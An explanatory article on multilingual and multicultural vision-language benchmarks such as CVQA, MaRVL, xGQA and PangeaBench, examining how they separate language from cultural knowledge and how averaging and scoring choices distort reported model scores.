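# Benchmarks for Multilingual and Multicultural Vision-Language Models: What They Measure and What They Miss

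## What does a multilingual and multicultural vision-language benchmark test?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can answer the question "What is the man on the left selling?" about a street photograph. Most VLMs combine an image encoder and a language model that developers first train separately. The image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model takes in those numbers and the words of the question, then writes the reply. Developers build and demonstrate these systems mostly in English, and Manea and Libovický (2025) report in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* that performance in less-resourced languages lags significantly behind.

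A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that anyone can use to score different models. Each item has an image, a question, a reference answer and a scoring rule. The usual task is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about the image in its own words or by choosing an option.

### Formats and scoring

Multiple choice is the easiest format to score. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tests local knowledge from 30 countries. Annotators wrote each question with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones, so random guessing scores about 25%. The letter from A to D that a generative model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025) also uses four options but requires the model to write its choice in a set format. It reports accuracy both over all questions and over only those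 where the model produced a valid choice.

True/false items are even simpler. *M²CQA*, the dataset from *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026), pairs pictures of markets, clothing and historical sites from the Middle East and North Africa with statements that the model must judge true or false one at a time. If half the statements are true, guessing scores 50%, so a score of 60% is a much weaker result than 60% on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%.

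Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use but harder to mark. A model may write "badger" where the reference answer is "European badger", and a simple string comparison would mark it wrong. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference. Peinl and Tischler (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, used three such judges, which agreed almost perfectly. The researchers still had to decide by hand what counted as correct. They accepted "badger" but rejected "duck" and "fish" as too coarse.

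In captioning, the model describes a picture, and a formula measures how many words or letter sequences its description shares with human ones. Manea and Libovický warn that these overlap measures run on different scales in different languages, so a higher score in Spanish than in Thai does not necessarily mean the Spanish captions are better.

### The language of the question and the culture in the picture

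A low score on a Tamil test can mean that the model handles Tamil badly, or that it cannot recognise things from Tamil Nadu. The language of the question and the culture in the picture can vary separately. For example, there are four cases if the question "What is the name of this dish?" is asked in English or Tamil about a photograph of a pizza or a dosa, a thin, crisp South Indian pancake made from fermented rice and lentil batter. The pizza counts as the "familiar" picture because English-centred image collections are full of pizzas, though a cook in Chennai would find the dosa more familiar.

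An English question about the pizza tests little more than whether the model can do the task. If the model answers it correctly but fails when the same question is in Tamil, the problem is reading or writing Tamil, since the picture is the same. A model that answers "crêpe" to the English question about the dosa understood the question but didn't recognize the dish. A user in Chennai would type the Tamil question about the dosa, but a wrong answer to it could come from trouble with either the language or the dish, and that item alone can't show which.

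Peinl and Tischler applied this design to German. They collected about 700 pictures of German animals, plants, celebrities, sights, cars and supermarket products, and about 700 of international counterparts. They asked about each picture in both languages. They ran their main tests in December 2024 and January 2025. The scores below are for Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba.

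| Question | Picture | Dish example | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, German test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Familiar | English question, pizza | 74.6% |
| Local language | Familiar | Tamil question, pizza | 66.3% |
| English | Local | English question, dosa | 61.0% |
| Local language | Local | Tamil question, dosa | 53.5% |

Switching from English to German lowers scores by about 8 points with either set of pictures, and switching from international to German pictures lowers them by about 13 points in either language. The 8-point drop is a language gap, which is the difference between a model's score on questions in English and its score on the same or comparable questions in another language.

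The averages combine two different failures. Qwen named over 91% of the international celebrities but only 17 to 18% of the German ones, and the language of the question made almost no difference. For animals, the language did matter. On the German animal pictures, Qwen gave the right common name 57% of the time in English and 26% in German. When the German question asked for the scientific name, it was right 71% of the time, so it had often identified the animal but lacked the German word.

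The 13 points call for some caution because the German and international pictures show different things. Peinl and Tischler had no human comparison group, and they concede that many Germans might not recognise every celebrity or animal in the set. Some of the picture effect may arise simply because the subjects are obscure.

The 8 points are cleaner because they come from parallel items, meaning the same question about the same image in several languages. But other factors can still change along with the language. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026), an audit of six Indian languages, lists translation quality, how the model's software splits up the script, and whether a program can extract the answer from the reply. English text inside the images matters too, and 43% of the items in that audit had some.

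Training also links language and culture. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) paired both Western and East Asian images with prompts in both English and Chinese. One East Asian item resembles the dosa question. It asks "What food is this?", and the answer is *youtiao*, a Chinese fried dough stick. They defined Western bias as a model's score on the Western items divided by its score on the East Asian ones, so 1 means no bias. Nearly every model they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored above 1, and prompting in Chinese did not reliably lower the ratio.

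They then trained pairs of VLMs that differed only in the language model, one trained mostly on English text and the other on English and Chinese. The bilingual version showed less Western bias, even when the prompts were in English. Training on Chinese text seems to help a model with East Asian images. A benchmark can test language ability and cultural knowledge separately, but a developer who adds training text in a language may well improve both.

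### xGQA and MaRVL

Two datasets from 2021 show the difference between "multilingual" and "multicultural" in its purest form.

xGQA began as an English test. The makers of the original, GQA, had produced its questions with software that filled templates from the objects and relations recorded for each photograph in a collection called Visual Genome. Pfeiffer, Geigle and colleagues (2021), in *xGQA*, took 12,578 of these questions, about 398 photographs, and hired university students to translate them into their native languages: German, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, Bengali, Korean and Chinese. The questions are short and plain, such as "Is it red or blue?" A smaller size also circulates. *Centurio* (2025) gives 9,666 questions on 300 images, which is the test portion left after Pfeiffer and colleagues had set some photographs aside for training and development.

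The questions in xGQA come in eight languages, but the photographs are the same in each and the answers stay in English. None of the content is about places such as Bengal or Korea, where some of these languages are spoken. M3P, the best-known multilingual model of the time, scored 58% in English and averaged 20% in the other seven languages. Pfeiffer and colleagues attributed part of that drop to the answer format, since a model that read "red or blue" in Bengali had to respond with an English label.

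In *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) objected that standard image collections such as Visual Genome derive from a list of concepts in WordNet, an English lexical database, and lean towards North America and Western Europe. For their benchmark, MaRVL, they instead had native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish choose the concepts. Five speakers of each language named common things from their own surroundings in 18 broad fields, such as musical instruments. Liu and colleagues kept the most popular concepts that at least two speakers had named, which left 86 to 96 per language. Other native speakers then searched for pictures of each concept.

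A professional linguist was given four pairs of pictures of one concept and wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. The model has to decide whether the sentence is true of each pair. The benchmark has 5,670 of these true/false examples, based on 4,914 images. About a fifth of the concepts, such as dosa, have no entry in the English WordNet; among the Tamil concepts, the share is 30%. People answered a sample of the examples with 96% accuracy.

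Liu and colleagues also tested all four cases for Chinese, using NLVR2, an English test in the same format whose pictures come from web searches for WordNet concepts. Their model mUNITER scored 72% on a sample of NLVR2 in English and 56% on a human translation of that sample into Chinese. On MaRVL's Chinese items, it scored 61% in human English translation and 57% in the original. Changing only the language lowered the score by 16 points and changing only the concepts lowered it by 11, but changing both lowered it by only about 15. This is probably because guessing gets 50%, so a model already at 56% can't drop much further. A benchmark that reported only the last of the four scores would have shown that the model was weak, but not whether the language or the concepts were responsible.

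The two datasets also test for different ideals, which Manea and Libovický call language neutrality and cultural awareness. A neutral model should give equivalent answers about a photograph of a dog in every language. A culturally aware model should take into account that calling someone a dog is an insult in Arabic and Chinese, while dogs stand for loyalty in the West. Neutrality is easier to measure, because parallel items allow a direct comparison between languages. MaRVL's items aren't parallel, so if a model does worse in Tamil than in Turkish, its Tamil may be weaker, or the Tamil annotators may have written harder sentences about less common things.

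Later benchmarks cover nearly every combination of the two properties, so the word "multicultural" in a title doesn't indicate how many languages a benchmark includes. MVL-SIB covers 199 languages with 70 images. CulturalVQA has 2,378 image-question pairs from 11 countries, according to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), and every question is in English. *VULCA-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers eight artistic traditions, with critiques in Chinese and English. BanglaVerse, the dataset of *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026), covers only Bengali culture, with 1,152 images and text in four languages and five dialects. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) is limited to one language, Polish, and one country, with 2,366 questions on 1,117 images.

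### What stands in for culture

Culture can't be measured directly, so every benchmark relies on a cultural proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a country, a state or a language. The idea comes from *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed more than 90 studies of text-only models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Each study defined it implicitly through its choice of data.

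Adilazuarda and colleagues sort proxies for culture into two groups. Demographic proxies specify whose culture is tested, most often by region or language. Semantic proxies specify which part of life the questions cover, such as food, kinship or etiquette. A benchmark normally needs one of each, for example a particular country and its festivals.

Romero and colleagues state that CVQA's proxy for culture is what people in a place generally know about its dishes, history and landmarks. They sort the questions into 39 country-language pairs because neither country nor language is enough by itself. Mexico and Spain share Spanish, for example, and Indonesia has Javanese as well as Indonesian. Ananthram and colleagues use where a picture was taken and the labeller's language as their proxies, and call this a simplification.

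What a score can mean depends on the benchmark's proxy for culture. On CulturalVQA, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored between 43% and 72% depending on the country. Each country's score is based on an average of a couple of hundred questions about food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) calls such proxies "partial windows", and critics say that country in particular is too coarse a proxy.

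### Where the items come from

Benchmark builders have four usual ways of getting their items.

The first approach is to translate an English test, as Pfeiffer and colleagues did. Roughly two-thirds of the 23 multilingual benchmarks that Manea and Libovický reviewed do this. Translation produces the same questions in each language at modest cost, but it also keeps the English test's topics and pictures, and translation errors can change which answer is correct.

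Benchmarks can avoid translation by using local exams. For Kaleidoscope, Salazar and colleagues gathered 20,911 multiple-choice questions in 18 languages from government websites, question banks and other public sources. Teachers and examiners wrote the questions for people taking the exam in that language, and 55% of them need an image. But a geometry problem doesn't test cultural knowledge just because it is written in Telugu. The exams also differ by language, with the Hindi questions covering 12 subjects and the Serbian questions only one.

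In native writing, used for both MaRVL and CVQA, a fluent speaker writes the question in the tested language from the start. CVQA's contributors chose an image, preferably their own photograph so that it would not be in any model's training data, wrote up to three questions about it and translated each into English. A second person from the same country-language group checked the result. Qualified writers are hard to find. For MaRVL, Liu and colleagues could recruit only two to four per language, so one writer's habits can affect the score for a whole language.

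The last way is to have a model generate the questions and people correct them. For *MaXM* (2022), software turned existing image captions into questions and answers in seven languages, and annotators then validated the output. This method scales well, but while reviewers can fix bad questions, they seldom add good ones that the software didn't produce.

Some widely quoted scores blend several of these methods. PangeaBench, a suite that includes both xGQA and MaRVL, is the most prominent case.

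## What does PangeaBench measure, and how should its scores be read?

PangeaBench is a collection of 14 datasets that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in October 2024 with their own VLM, Pangea-7B. *Pangea* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benchmark covers 47 languages. Nine of the datasets contain images and fall into five task types: chat about a picture, captioning, cultural understanding, multilingual VQA, and reasoning about school and university subjects. The other five are text-only and test question answering, translation and reasoning.

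Pangea-7B joins an image encoder to Alibaba's language model Qwen2-7B. Yue and colleagues trained it on about 6 million examples in 39 languages, 40% of them in English. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translated English examples into the other languages. For cultural material, they started with 10 million web images, used a small language model to check the short description attached to each, and dropped the roughly 60% that had no tie to a particular country. Further filtering left about a million images, and Gemini wrote captions and questions for them in the local language. In a smaller trial with 500,000 examples, the multilingual score peaked at 38.7% when 40% of the examples were in English and fell sharply when all of them were.

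On the nine image datasets, Pangea-7B averaged 52.8 in languages other than English, 10.9 points more than the best earlier open model, Meta's Llama-3.2-11B. The meaning of that lead depends on the datasets, which have little in common.

| Dataset | Languages | Pictures | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xChatBench | 7 | Web search by two annotators | Handwritten English, GPT-4o translation, corrections by native speakers | GPT-4o grades from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0–100 |
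| M-LlavaBench | 10 | An English chat test | Translations of that test | Judge model's rating relative to a reference answer |
| CVQA | 29, plus English | Local contributors' choice, often their own photographs | Native-written | Accuracy, four options |
| MaRVL | 5, plus English | Web search by native speakers | Native-written | Accuracy, true/false |
| XM100 | 36 | 100 photographs, the same for all languages | Human captions in each language | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) |
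| xGQA | 8 | Visual Genome | English templates, human translation | Accuracy |
| MaXM | 7 | Photographs matched to each language's regions | Software-made questions, human checks | Accuracy |
| xMMMU | 7 | University-level course material | GPT-4o translation | Accuracy |
| M3Exam | 7 | Official school exams | Official school exams | Accuracy |

Only CVQA and MaRVL combine local pictures with native-written text, and Yue and colleagues classify these two as tests of cultural understanding. MaXM is a borderline case. *Pangea* presents it as a test that addresses cultural diversity, but a year later *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (Nyandwi, Song and colleagues, 2025) listed it as translation-based with no cultural focus, although the later paper's four authors had all worked on Pangea.

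### xMMMU, XM100 and xChatBench

Yue and colleagues made three of the nine image datasets themselves, in each case starting from English material or an existing collection.

xMMMU consists of 300 questions drawn at random from MMMU, an English test of university-level questions about charts, diagrams, chemical structures and other images. OpenAI's GPT-4o translated them into Arabic, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It produced several translations of each question and translated each one back into English. xMMMU uses the version whose back-translation had the highest BLEU score against the original question, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. This is an easy way to remove garbled translations, but it favours literal ones, because a sentence that stays close to the English wording is the most likely to come back unchanged. A wrong technical term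 also gets through if GPT-4o turns it back into the original English term.

Because xMMMU's questions are parallel across languages, its scores can be compared directly to measure a language gap. Pangea-7B's score fell 2.0 points, from 45.7% in English to 43.7% in the other languages, while GPT-4o's fell 10.8 points, from 69.1% to 58.3%. The smaller drop doesn't make Pangea the better multilingual reasoner, since a model that fails most of the questions in English has fewer correct answers to lose in other languages. With only 300 questions, sampling error alone also gives a score in any one language a margin of nearly 6 points either way.

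XM100 is a smaller version of Crossmodal-3600, a captioning dataset with 3,600 photographs and captions in 36 languages. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 photographs for each language, from regions where people speak it. Many of the photographs and captions were similar, so Yue and colleagues used software to sort the English captions into 100 groups by meaning and took one photograph from each group. XM100 uses the same 100 photographs for all 36 languages, which makes comparisons between languages fairer and the test much faster to run. However, few of the photographs used to test a language now come from regions where people speak it, fewer than three on average.

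The metric, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both captions, with gaps allowed. GPT-4o scored 30.9 in Vietnamese, 0.4 in Chinese, and 0.0 in both Japanese and Thai, though it can describe a photograph in all four languages. One possible explanation is that Chinese, Japanese, and Thai are written without spaces between words, which can cause scoring software to fail. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Cambrian-8B, a much weaker model, scored 11.3 in Chinese. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero in Vietnamese and Ukrainian but 55.4 in Indonesian. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have the same multilingual average, 19.1, but given these anomalies, it would be a mistake to conclude that they caption equally well.

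xChatBench is the most carefully built of the three. Two annotators looked for pictures to suit ten kinds of task, including charts, handwriting, artworks and jokes, and wrote 50 instructions. Each instruction has its own reference answer and its own description of what a reply must contain to earn each grade from 1 to 5. Four other people checked the items, and the annotators revised any that failed. GPT-4o then translated them into Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, and native speakers on the team corrected whatever sounded unnatural.

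GPT-4o also grades each reply. It is given the instruction, the reply, the reference answer and the grading scheme, and writes a comment before giving a grade. Yue and colleagues subtract 1 from the average grade and multiply by 25 to get a score out of 100. Pangea-7B's multilingual score of 35.8 corresponds to an average grade of about 2.4, and GPT-4o's 64.4 to about 3.6.

Many English-centred models replied in English whatever the language of the question. Because the user may not read English, Yue and colleagues ran a language detector over the replies and gave any reply in the wrong language a grade of 1, which becomes a score of 0. This is sensible, but it means that a low score can come from bad answers or from good answers in the wrong language. LLaVA-Next-7B, an open model from 2024, fell from 40.5 in English to 18.9 in the other languages, and the figures don't show how much of that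 fall came from each cause.

The pictures are the same in every language. One item in the Japanese set shows a tearful cat with an English caption about a friend who goes offline just after you message them. The instruction asks in Japanese why this is funny, and Pangea-7B earned a 4 for its answer. A high score on such items shows that a model can explain an English-language internet joke in Japanese, but it is little evidence of what the model knows about Japan.

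GPT-4o was thus the translator, the judge and one of the models being tested. This did not obviously help it on xMMMU, where its lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro shrank from 3.3 points in English to 0.6 in the translated languages. On xChatBench, its lead grew from 4 points in English to 10 in the other languages. GPT-4o may be better at chat in those languages, but its lead could also have grown because it gave higher scores to answers in its own style.

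### Where the 10.9 points come from

The score of 52.8 is the plain mean of nine dataset scores, each averaged over the languages other than English. The last column below shows how much each dataset contributes to Pangea's overall lead over Llama, calculated as Pangea's lead on that dataset divided by nine.

| Dataset | Pangea-7B | Llama-3.2-11B | GPT-4o | Lead over Llama | Share of overall lead |
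|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xChatBench | 35.8 | 27.8 | 64.4 | +8.0 | +0.9 |
| M-LlavaBench | 89.5 | 58.2 | 100.4 | +31.3 | +3.5 |
| CVQA | 57.2 | 61.4 | 79.4 | −4.2 | −0.5 |
| MaRVL | 79.0 | 58.1 | 82.1 | +20.9 | +2.3 |
| XM100 | 14.2 | 4.5 | 19.1 | +9.7 | +1.1 |
| xGQA | 60.2 | 45.4 | 51.0 | +14.8 | +1.6 |
| MaXM | 53.3 | 43.9 | 65.4 | +9.4 | +1.0 |
| xMMMU | 43.7 | 41.4 | 58.3 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| M3Exam | 42.1 | 36.6 | 61.0 | +5.5 | +0.6 |
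| **Mean** | **52.8** | **41.9** | **64.6** | **+10.9** | |

About a third of the lead comes from M-LlavaBench. Its data files, NeuLab's *PangeaBench-multilingual-llava-bench*, hold just 60 questions in each of ten languages. A judge model rates the VLM's answer and a reference answer, and the score is the first rating as a percentage of the second, so a model that beats the reference gets more than 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 106.6, while Molmo-7B-D, an open model that scored 95.9 in English, got 13.8. On xMMMU, the models range only from 25.2 to 58.3. In a plain mean, the dataset with the widest spread affects the ranking most, whether or not it is the best test.

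M-LlavaBench probably isn't the best test. Its judge rates helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail from general instructions. Yue and colleagues wrote xChatBench because earlier research had found that such loose criteria can lead to ratings that differ from people's. Pangea-7B reaches 89% of GPT-4o's score on M-LlavaBench but only 56% on xChatBench, where the judge has a specific grading scheme. Without M-LlavaBench, Pangea's average lead over Llama falls from 10.9 to 8.3 points.

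The other scores don't share a common scale either, because guessing gives about 50% on MaRVL and about 25% on CVQA, M3Exam and xMMMU. A model that guessed on these four and scored zero on everything else would still average about 14. Llama's 58.1 on MaRVL is only about 8 points above chance, while its 61.4 on CVQA is about 36 points above.

CVQA is also the dataset on which Pangea-7B trails, and it tests local knowledge in local languages most directly. GPT-4o leads Pangea-7B there by 22 points, about twice its lead on the full average. Someone choosing a model for questions about everyday life in Ethiopia or Indonesia would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the scores of 52.8 and 41.9.

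Llama's published scores on CVQA and xMMMU are uncertain. The main results table in *Pangea* gives it 61.4 on CVQA in local languages and 70.2 in English, but the appendix reverses these scores. According to the appendix, Llama answered 57.9% of the questions from Rwanda correctly in Kinyarwanda and only 40.4% in English. That is hard to believe of a model built mainly on English, so the appendix probably has Llama's two rows swapped, and Molmo's too. On xMMMU, Llama scores 41.4 in the main table and 34.0 in the appendix. The lower figure matches the scores listed for each language, and using it would raise Pangea's overall lead to 11.7.

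The same averaging affects the language gap. Pangea-7B averaged 59.9 in English and 52.8 in the other languages, a difference of 7.1 points. More than half of that comes from M3Exam and XM100. In M3Exam, the English and Thai questions come from different exams, so a lower Thai score may only mean that the Thai exam is harder. XM100 uses word overlap, which has a different scale in each language. MaXM uses different pictures for each language, and there GPT-4o did better in the other languages (65.4) than in English (60.7). The parallel datasets, read one at a time, are a better measure of how much a model loses outside English. Compared with its English scores, Pangea-7B scored 2.0 points lower in the other languages on xMMMU and 10.2 lower on xChatBench, but 5.3 higher on M-LlavaBench.

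### Practice on the source tasks

Pangea-7B beat GPT-4o on xGQA, 60.2 to 51.0. It lost on every other dataset in the table, usually by a wide margin, so the xGQA result needs an explanation.

Pangea-7B's 6 million training examples include 40,000 questions from a Russian version of GQA, the English source of xGQA. Another million examples come from Cambrian, a large English collection that may contain more GQA questions. Training on GQA's template questions teaches a model what kind of short answer counts as correct, though there is no sign that Pangea-7B trained on the test questions themselves.

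The English scores support the same conclusion. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small 2023 model whose developers had trained it on GQA, scored 62.0 on the English questions, while GPT-4o scored 55.8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.2. GPT-4o is unlikely to be worse than LLaVA-1.5 at understanding images. It probably gave correct answers in words that the scoring rule did not accept.

The Russian questions in particular don't seem to have helped, since Pangea-7B scored lower in Russian (60.4) than in German (61.6) or Portuguese (61.8). Whatever it learned about the format carried over to all the languages.

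This carry-over from English is a real achievement. On xGQA, LLaVA-Next-7B and Pangea-7B scored almost the same in English (64.8 and 64.7), but LLaVA-Next-7B averaged 37.8 in the other languages and scored 11.5 in Bengali. Pangea-7B scored 58.9 in Bengali, and its average drop from English was 4.5 points, compared with 4.8 for GPT-4o. On this test, the size of the drop is better evidence of carry-over than the score itself, and by that measure Pangea-7B is about equal to GPT-4o.

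Pangea's training data also includes 93,000 examples from NLVR2, an English dataset with the same true/false format as MaRVL. Pangea-7B scored 87.0 on MaRVL in English, and GPT-4o scored 81.4. In the other languages, Pangea-7B averaged 79.0 and GPT-4o 82.1, and the two were 11 points apart in Tamil. Training on this format seems to have raised Pangea's scores, but this time the gain did not fully carry over to the other languages.

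MaRVL and xGQA account for 4.0 points of Pangea-7B's 10.9-point average lead over Llama, and adding M-LlavaBench brings the total to 7.4. On the remaining six datasets, Pangea-7B leads by an average of 5.1 points. It was probably still the better multilingual model, but by about half the overall margin.

### How many languages have a cultural task

PangeaBench's 14 datasets test most of its languages on more than text-only tasks such as translation. The result tables in *Pangea* name about 55 languages, somewhat more than the advertised 47, and 30 of them besides English have a test of cultural understanding. CVQA covers 29 of these, and MaRVL adds Turkish.

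Another eight languages have visual questions but no cultural ones: Afrikaans, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Thai and Vietnamese. For 13 more, including Polish, Persian, Ukrainian, Māori and Quechua, the only visual task is captioning the 100 photographs in XM100. Basque, Burmese and Yoruba are tested only on text.

Surprisingly, although Hindi has five visual datasets, more than almost any other language, all five consist of translated questions, captions of shared photographs or questions generated by software. The published CVQA results cover 36 of that benchmark's 39 country-language pairs. For India, they include Bengali, Tamil and Telugu but not Hindi.

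The languages covered also differ widely in how much they affect the multilingual average. Thirteen of them, including Amharic, Igbo, Sinhala and Kinyarwanda, appear in only one visual dataset, CVQA. Kinyarwanda is one of 36 pairs in CVQA, which is one of nine datasets, so it has a weight of about 0.3% in the average. Chinese appears in eight of the nine and has a weight of about 11.5%. If a model's Chinese score rose by 3 points and its Kinyarwanda score fell by 100, the average would still go up.

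The 52.8 excludes the text-only datasets. Yue and colleagues report them separately to check whether learning to process images had damaged the language model. Its performance fell little, if at all. Pangea-7B averaged 54.3 in languages other than English, compared with 54.5 for Qwen2, the language model it is built on. These tables also need careful reading. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, all seven models scored exactly 0.0 in Bengali, including Qwen2, which scored 45.6 in Thai. A marking error is a more likely cause than all seven models failing all 250 problems.

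### Later papers and newer scores

Researchers have mostly used individual datasets from PangeaBench rather than the whole benchmark. *DiM3* (2026), which merges multilingual and multimodal models, uses five of the benchmark's nine image datasets, and *VFA* (2026) uses seven. *VFA* uses CVQA to choose its method's settings, so CVQA is not an independent test of that method.

Nyandwi and colleagues (2025) report the fullest set of newer scores. They created CulturalPangea-7B by further training Pangea-7B on millions of questions about people, places, foods and buildings, which they generated from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The scores below are for languages other than English. The GPT-4o scores are from *Pangea*, and the rest are from Nyandwi and colleagues, whose scores for Pangea-7B differ slightly from the originals.

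| Model | CVQA | MaRVL | MaXM | M3Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 79.4 | 82.1 | 65.4 | 61.0 |
| Pangea-7B (2024) | 56.9 | 78.7 | 53.3 | 42.0 |
| Aya Vision 8B (2025) | 50.8 | 64.5 | 52.1 | 41.7 |
| CulturalPangea-7B (2025) | 59.1 | 80.3 | 53.9 | 46.7 |

Nyandwi and colleagues report an average gain of 5.0 points over Pangea-7B, but this average has the same weakness as the earlier one. They dropped four of the nine datasets and added two others, and one of the additions, MERLIN, accounts for 43% of the gain. MERLIN tests whether a model can name the people and things in news articles with pictures. The training data included about 90,000 examples of this same task, in the same five languages plus English, though the researchers removed items that overlapped with the test. On the five datasets kept from PangeaBench, the average gain is 3.3 points. Almost half of the improvement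 on one of them, M3Exam, comes from Vietnamese, where Pangea-7B scored 19.8, worse than guessing.

Scores from different papers can't be safely compared. On XM100, Pangea-7B scores 14.2 in the original paper and 29.7 in the 2025 paper. The model and photographs are the same, but the 2025 paper lists a different metric, CIDEr, which gives more weight to rare words. On CVQA, the 2025 paper gives Llama-3.2-11B a score of 69.6, well ahead of CulturalPangea. That is close to Llama's English score in the main table of *Pangea*, so the apparent mix-up in *Pangea*'s appendix may have been repeated in the 2025 paper.

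Average scores can also differ because papers include different languages. In *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MaXM and got almost exactly the same result in each language as Yue and colleagues had, which is reassuring about the test. Yet their average is 24.7, compared with 20.4 for Yue and colleagues, because only Du and colleagues include English. Du and colleagues' training method raised the average from 24.7 to 32.4 on MaXM and from 32.2 to 35.6 on xMMMU. These scores are from August 2026, but the underlying model dates from 2023, so they indicate whether the method helps, not what current models can do.

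None of these papers reports all nine image datasets. The highest full averages here are still GPT-4o's 64.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 62.5, both from 2024 and too old to represent the state of the art.

Some researchers have moved to other tests. *TowerVision* (Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with Pangea, evaluated its models on ALM-Bench, a cultural benchmark with questions in 100 languages. On the multilingual part, CulturalPangea-7B scored 65.2 and Aya Vision 8B 77.3. Two general-purpose open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored 83.6 and 84.5, and TowerVision-9B came first with 85.2. But Nyandwi and colleagues had also used ALM-Bench two months earlier, and in their results CulturalPangea-7B led Aya Vision by 63.5 to 55.1. CulturalPangea's score was similar in both papers, but Aya Vision's was 22 points higher in *TowerVision*, which reversed the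 order of the two models. Nyandwi and colleagues tested 38 languages, while *TowerVision* tested 23, most of them European, and the mix of question types may also have differed.

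## What do benchmarks written by native speakers and local examiners show?

CVQA, the part of PangeaBench on which Pangea-7B trailed Llama, is one of the few VLM tests with questions that people originally wrote in the tested language. Afri-MCQA uses the same method for 15 African languages. Kaleidoscope and the older M3Exam reuse exams that local examiners set for local candidates. None of the four translates its questions from English, but they differ considerably in how much they cover local life.

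### Building CVQA

Romero and colleagues found their annotators through language communities and their own research contacts. Each had to be fluent in the language and know the local culture. About 89% had lived in the country for more than 16 years. Many were between 18 and 30, and only about a third were women, so the "common knowledge" in CVQA leans towards what young men know. Anyone who contributed at least 100 validated questions became a co-author, which is why the paper has more than 70 authors.

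Each picture belonged to one of ten categories, such as food, vehicles or pop culture. Few people have their own photographs of celebrities or distant landmarks, so Romero and colleagues also allowed images from openly licensed collections such as Wikimedia Commons. Annotators blurred the faces of private individuals and any text that gave away the answer.

Each question had to depend on the picture. It also had to make sense without the four answer options, so that researchers could use it as a free-text question. One annotator wrote the question in the local language and translated it into English by hand. A second annotator then checked for typing errors, questions with no cultural content and questions people could answer without the picture.

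The resulting benchmark has 10,374 questions on 5,239 images, in 31 languages. Each of the 39 country-language pairs has at least 200 questions, and the average is about 270.

CVQA has each question in both English and the local language, so it can measure how a model's performance differs between the two. The English version is the translation, so any meaning lost in translating lowers the English score. xGQA and xMMMU were translated from English, so any awkward or misleading wording from translation is in the other languages.

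### CVQA's results from 2024

The scores below are from the original paper. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, and guessing gives 25%.

| Model | English | Local languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 74.3% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9% | 68.5% | +1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6% | 35.5% | −14.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0% | 31.9% | −17.1 |
| mBLIP-mT0 | 31.3% | 30.9% | −0.4 |

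The open models lost most of their ability outside English. LLaVA-1.5-7B was about 25 points above guessing in English but only about 10 points above it in the local languages. GPT-4o lost almost nothing, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better in the local languages. But a small gap can also mean that a model did poorly even in English. mBLIP-mT0, which was designed for 96 languages, lost only 0.4 points, but it was barely better than guessing in English.

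For GPT-4o, the 1.1-point gap is much smaller than the differences between papers. Yue and colleagues, using slightly fewer country-language pairs, measured 79.4% for the same model in languages other than English, 5 points more than Romero and colleagues did.

Scores for individual countries vary far more. On Brazil's set, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 60.7% in English and 51.2% in Portuguese, while on Mongolia's it scored 40.0% in English and 27.6% in Mongolian. The lower English score for Mongolia suggests that the model had trouble with the pictures or topics as well as the language.

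CVQA has seven Spanish-language sets, which allow comparisons between countries without a difference in language. When Du and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on them in 2026, it scored 67.0% on Spain's set, 60.7% on Chile's, 48.3% on Mexico's and 43.5% on Uruguay's. The model may have learned more about Spain than about Uruguay. But Romero and colleagues warn that annotators in some places wrote simpler "what is" questions than others, so comparisons between countries may not be fair. Without human scores for each set, it is impossible to tell whether the model scored lower on Uruguay's set because it had learned less about the country or because the questions were harder.

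Romero and colleagues also ran three further analyses on the six open models.

**Naming the country.** Adding the country's name to the prompt raised LLaVA's English score from 48.3% to 49.6% but lowered mBLIP-mT0's from 34.1% to 31.3%. The other changes were smaller. The name helps only if a model has learned something about the country, and these models may have learned too little.

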